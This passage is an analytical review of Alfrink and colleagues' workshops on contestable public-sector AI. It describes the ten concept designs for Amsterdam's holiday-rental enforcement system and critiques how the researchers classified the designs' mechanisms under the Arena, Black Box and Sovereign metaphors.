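Alfrink and colleagues added a strip at the bottom of the infographic late in the design process that shows why a government would want contestability. In the strip, stakeholders jointly establish norms, developers build a system, the system makes decisions, and operators explain and justify them. People then contest the decisions, and the system's accountability and legitimacy increase.

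This fits oddly with Mouffe's theory. The joint norms at the start look like the kind of consensus she distrusts, and the steady rise suggests that disputes bring everyone closer to a system they can all accept. That is plausible for errors, since few people would want to undo the fix once developers stop the model from counting unfounded reports as violations.

It is less plausible for conflicts of values. If the council requires a second piece of evidence before an inspection, hosts may find enforcement more legitimate, while neighbours who hear tourists through the wall every weekend but cannot find the advertisement may find it less legitimate. It is unclear whether the system's legitimacy has gone up or down overall.

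The strip makes more sense if legitimacy depends on how the city handles disputes rather than on how few remain. The city could then become more legitimate while its residents disagreed as much as ever. Its legitimacy could also fall, for example if it stopped answering appeals, but the strip shows only a rise. Alfrink and colleagues use the strip to motivate the loops and do not test it on a working system. On Mouffe's view, if a later council won an election by promising quieter streets and then dropped the second-evidence rule, the system would not necessarily become less legitimate, as long as hosts could still contest the change.

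## What 18 designers made with the metaphor

In 2023, Alfrink and colleagues held five workshops to see whether professional designers who learned about the Arena would design more contestable systems. They recruited 18 designers through their own network, from Dutch agencies that had worked with the public sector and with AI or other data-driven technology. The designers averaged 14 years of professional experience. On a scale of one to five, they rated their knowledge of public-sector design at 3.7 and of design for AI at 2.7.

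### How the workshops ran

Each workshop lasted three hours and had three to five participants. Alfrink introduced contestable AI and the Arena, explained the infographic, and presented Amsterdam's rental system. Guided by the infographic, the designers then had to sketch one or more concept designs that would make the system more contestable. A concept design is an early sketch and description of a possible system. The designers spent about 40 minutes sketching, alone or together, and then presented their work in a recorded group discussion.

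Alfrink coded transcripts of these presentations, using the sketches for context. One designer said that if a violation is big, you have to go back to the person immediately. Alfrink coded this as a rule that large violations lead straight to an investigation, and grouped it with similar ideas under "differential treatment". Each group is a mechanism, meaning a process or technique that enables contestability. Mechanisms that resembled a feature of the infographic counted as existing, and the rest as new. The co-authors coded part of the material and reviewed the results.

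The analysis leaves out the rest of the group discussions and the evaluation forms the designers filled in after sketching. In the dissertation's final chapter, Alfrink reports that the designers generally liked the infographic and found it useful, easy to learn and flexible, but he gives no figures. The discussion guide has many questions about the infographic and none about the Arena, so how the designers responded to the metaphor can only be inferred from what they drew and how they described it.

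### The ten concept designs

The workshops produced ten designs:

- Workshop 1: a yearly assessment of every resident, a light outside each home that tourists are renting, and a scheme that matches people who have spare space with suitable tenants.
- Workshop 2: a report that shows residents the data about them and how the official sees their case, and lets them dispute it.
- Workshop 3: an open system that the public, developers and law enforcement keep improving through feedback.
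- Workshop 4: a pair of dashboards, a website that explains the algorithm and lets people contest a charge before paying it, and a procedure for neighbours and hosts to settle reports between themselves.
- Workshop 5: step-by-step help for hosts who break the rules by accident, and a circular process in which residents check the reports about them and officials see how certain each prediction is.

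The design for accidental rule-breakers follows an imaginary Airbnb host called Joke, a Dutch woman's name, who forgets her registration number. The system alerts her and tells her how to fix this. If she doesn't respond, or disputes the decision, an enforcement officer steps in. She can also visit an "open desk", where a civil servant explains her case and may let her correct the data. If an officer visits her home, she can read the officer's checklist and start an objection on the spot.

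In the neighbour design, a host learns that someone has reported them, but not who, and sees a preview of the algorithm's assessment. The host can contest the report or the assessment, or offer to make amends. If the person who reported them is satisfied, the matter ends.

One of the two dashboards shows people who have been fined which factors influenced the decision. The other shows policy-makers and the public how often the system finds fraud, which features matter most, and whether the model is becoming biased.

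Alfrink and colleagues recorded which mechanisms each design contains. They counted a mechanism as partially present if the description referred to it only once or twice. Their results add up as follows:

| Mechanism | What it does | Fully present | Partially present |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Existing* | | | |
| Intervention requests | Let people contest a decision | 4 | 3 |
| Tools for scrutiny | Tell the public how the system works | 3 | 4 |
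| Explanations | Describe how a decision came about | 3 | 3 |
| Interactive controls | Let officials or residents correct a prediction or its data | 3 | 1 |
| Participatory system development | Involves citizens in building the system | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Looks for patterns across appeals | 0 | 2 |
| Participatory policy-making | Involves citizens in making the policy | 0 | 2 |
| *New* | | | |
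| Input data revisions | Correct for bias in neighbours' reports, mostly by adding data | 2 | 3 |
| Differential treatment | Varies the penalty with the violation or the circumstances | 2 | 2 |
| Pro-active notifications | Tell people when they come under scrutiny | 2 | 2 |
| Pro-social behaviour incentives | Encourage rentals that benefit others and discourage harmful ones | 2 | 1 |
| Annual assessments | Send every resident a yearly file with a provisional risk score | 2 | 0 |

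Seven of the ten designs let people contest a decision, but only two include monitoring, the second-order loop, and both do so only partially. The open system from workshop 3 would publish data from monitoring appeals, and the circular process from workshop 5 would have developers check error rates at the investigation and fining stages.

This is a serious gap, because appeals alone don't fix a system's faults. The public dashboard shows patterns in the model's output but not in people's objections. It might show, for instance, that earlier cases at an address raise many scores, but not that hosts keep proving those cases unfounded.

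The designers may have run out of time. Agency designers also probably have more practice designing screens for individuals than designing a city's internal reporting. But the infographic gave monitoring its own panel, and most of the designers did not use it.

The counts also depend on how much people talked. According to Alfrink, the description of the workshop 3 design runs to 3,090 words, almost a third of all the material. That design contains nine of the twelve mechanisms, while the two dashboards, which took 388 words to describe, contain three.

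### The Black Box and the Sovereign

Alfrink and colleagues next asked which metaphor each mechanism expresses. They considered the nine most prominent ones, leaving out monitoring and the two kinds of participation, and assigned four to the Arena:

- Interactive controls give officials room for judgement and let residents ask for a different calculation.
- Intervention requests let people contest individual decisions, and in some designs lead to a real exchange of views.
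- Differential treatment allows a variety of outcomes, which can make a system more pluralistic.
- Input data revisions open the data to dispute and create new relations between the people who report and the people they report.

They thought the other five fitted two rival metaphors better. They found these metaphors by abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. They call the metaphors their best assumptions about what the designers may have had in mind, and say further research should check whether the same ones appear elsewhere.

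In the Black Box metaphor, AI's main problem is that it is opaque, and the natural remedy is to open it up, as the field of explainable AI tries to do. The researchers assign explanations to the Black Box because most designs described the data and procedure behind a decision without justifying it. They assign tools for scrutiny to it for a similar reason, since most designs gave technical facts about the system but little about the norms that govern it. Pro-active notifications inform people without starting a dialogue, and it is unclear whether a recipient could halt the procedure before its next stage.

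Two of these three mechanisms come from the infographic, which calls for justifications as well as explanations. The designers mostly took up only the factual part, the explanations. This is one of the study's more informative results because it compares what the designers received with what they drew.

The Sovereign is the metaphor of AI as a benevolent, all-knowing overseer that coordinates society. People give up some freedom, and in return it guides them towards a common good defined in advance. Alfrink and colleagues assign annual assessments to this metaphor because nobody can escape the scoring and the city treats the scores as a favour that helps residents avoid sanctions. Residents could still vote against the policy, but politics would have no place in how officials carry it out. Pro-social incentives also belong here because they use data to steer behaviour, which takes the coordination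 of social life away from the neighbourhood.

The researchers then relate the three metaphors to the distinction between politics, post-politics and antipolitics in Alex Hochuli, George Hoare and Philip Cunliffe's book *The End of the End of History*. They consider the Arena political because people in it are meant to argue over how the government uses AI and hold its operators to account. The Black Box is post-political because it presents a political problem as one that more information would solve. The Sovereign is antipolitical because it responds to the frustrations of democracy by putting a machine in charge.

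These labels describe the metaphors better than the designs, because most designs mix mechanisms from more than one metaphor. By the researchers' own classification, all ten designs contain at least one Arena mechanism, nine contain a Black Box mechanism and five contain a Sovereign mechanism.

That is a mixed result for the Arena. Alfrink developed the metaphor to keep designers focused on contestability, because those who used the earlier guidelines had drifted towards transparency. Many of the designers in the workshops did the same. They may have drifted less than they would have without the metaphor, but the study has no earlier figures for comparison.

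### Does four out of nine make the Arena generative?

Alfrink and colleagues point out that two of the four existing mechanisms and two of the five new ones express the Arena. They take this as a sign that the designers thought of public AI in those terms, and conclude that the Arena is "suitably generative".

It is hard to reach this conclusion without a comparison group, because applying Schön's standard requires knowing what similar designers would have drawn without the metaphor. The designers also received the metaphor and the infographic together, so some may have copied an appeal channel from the infographic without thinking about an arena. The researchers call intervention requests a necessary part of any contestable system and are not surprised to find them. To separate the two influences, they could have given some groups an infographic without the existing one's visual references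 to competition and conflict, and never mentioned the Arena to them.

The new mechanisms are better evidence because the infographic did not supply them, but the rental case may have prompted them. Many designers would worry about false reports in a system that starts from neighbours' complaints, and input data revisions respond to that worry. The researchers' description of the case also mentions heavy fines for honest mistakes. If the researchers told the designers about these fines, differential treatment is an obvious response.

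The ratio is also hard to interpret because the paper does not say what result would have counted against the Arena, so it is unclear whether three out of nine would have been a failure. The three features left out of the nine all fit the Arena's emphasis on monitoring and on disputes over the whole system. Including them would give the Arena seven mechanisms out of twelve, though these three are among the ones the designers used least. Counting every appearance of the nine mechanisms in a design gives the Arena 20 out of 42, the Black Box 17 and the Sovereign five. The Arena's share is close to the original four-ninths, so counting appearances instead of kinds of mechanism changes little. But the result does depend on how the mechanisms were assigned, and several of those assignments are disputable.

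Differential treatment is one example. An officer can reduce a fine out of sympathy without the host having any right to argue for it, which is official discretion, not contestation. Alfrink and colleagues argue that varied penalties open up space for negotiation. That is plausible for the workshop 5 designs, where officials consider whether a host made an honest mistake, but less so for the space-sharing scheme, which sounds more like the Sovereign because the system weighs a person's past contributions against their bad behaviour and rewards those who keep contributing.

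Input data revisions raise a similar doubt. One design would log how many complaints each resident files and use the number when selecting cases. The city would learn more about its residents, but nobody would gain a way to object. Without the two new mechanisms, the Arena would contain two of the nine, both of which came from the infographic.

Other classifications seem to underrate the designers. The paper classes pro-active notifications as Black Box because they lack dialogue, but in the neighbour design the host can start to contest the report from the notification. That design comes closer than most to a meeting of two adversaries, but the paper credits it with neither interactive controls nor intervention requests. The paper also counts it as a partial example of pro-social incentives, a feature of the Sovereign, although the design lets neighbours settle the matter without the city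 as a direct intermediary.

The yearly assessment from workshop 1 is another odd fit. It is intrusive, but the file would also include a justification of the current policy, the views of different political parties, and advice on how to challenge the rules. Investigative journalists could inspect how the algorithm selects cases. Although the design expresses the Sovereign, it includes some of the justification and political argument that the researchers found lacking elsewhere.

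These problems arise because the researchers assign each mechanism to one metaphor, while the designers used the same mechanism in different ways. It would be more accurate to classify each use separately, by whether a particular notification or variable fine gives someone a chance to object and obliges someone else to answer.

The paper's summary table also mistakenly lists only four designs with intervention requests, whereas the detailed table has seven. It omits the space-sharing scheme, the open system and the two dashboards. The four it lists are the same as those for interactive controls in the row above, so this is probably a copying error. The summary also leaves the neighbour design out of pro-social incentives. Neither omission changes the ratio of four to nine, but anyone who relies on the summary will underestimate how often the designers provided for appeals.

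### The researchers' safeguards

Alfrink and colleagues took several precautions against reading too much into the designs. They preregistered the study in March 2023, filing their plan before they collected the data. They later narrowed the research question to the efficacy of the Arena and the analysis to the concept designs, and they disclose both changes. Fellow researchers examined the process from outside (peer debriefing), and the designers received a draft of the report to comment on (member checking). Alfrink and colleagues state that they advocate contestability and had worked with some of the participants before.

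These steps give good reason to trust the descriptions of the designs, but less reason to trust the claims about metaphors. A designer can confirm that they proposed a notification but may not have noticed which metaphor influenced it. Alfrink also helped create the framework, taught it to the designers, led the discussions and did most of the coding. Even a careful researcher in that position could see the Arena in designs where others would not.

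Other researchers can check this using the team's published archive, *Data underlying the publication "Envisioning Contestability Loops"* (2024), which contains the sketches, the transcripts of the designers' descriptions and the workshop documents. New coders could sort the mechanisms without knowing which metaphor the study favoured, and then measure how often they agreed. But they could not recover the designers' opinions of the Arena, because the archive lists no transcripts of the wider discussions.

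Alfrink acknowledges that the participants were colleagues who generally shared an outlook, and that research with agonistic aims would benefit from seeking out controversy. The team recruited only designers. Hosts, neighbours and enforcement officers would have had more to disagree about. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, including Alfrink, returned to illegal holiday rentals to ask what information and procedures decision subjects need.
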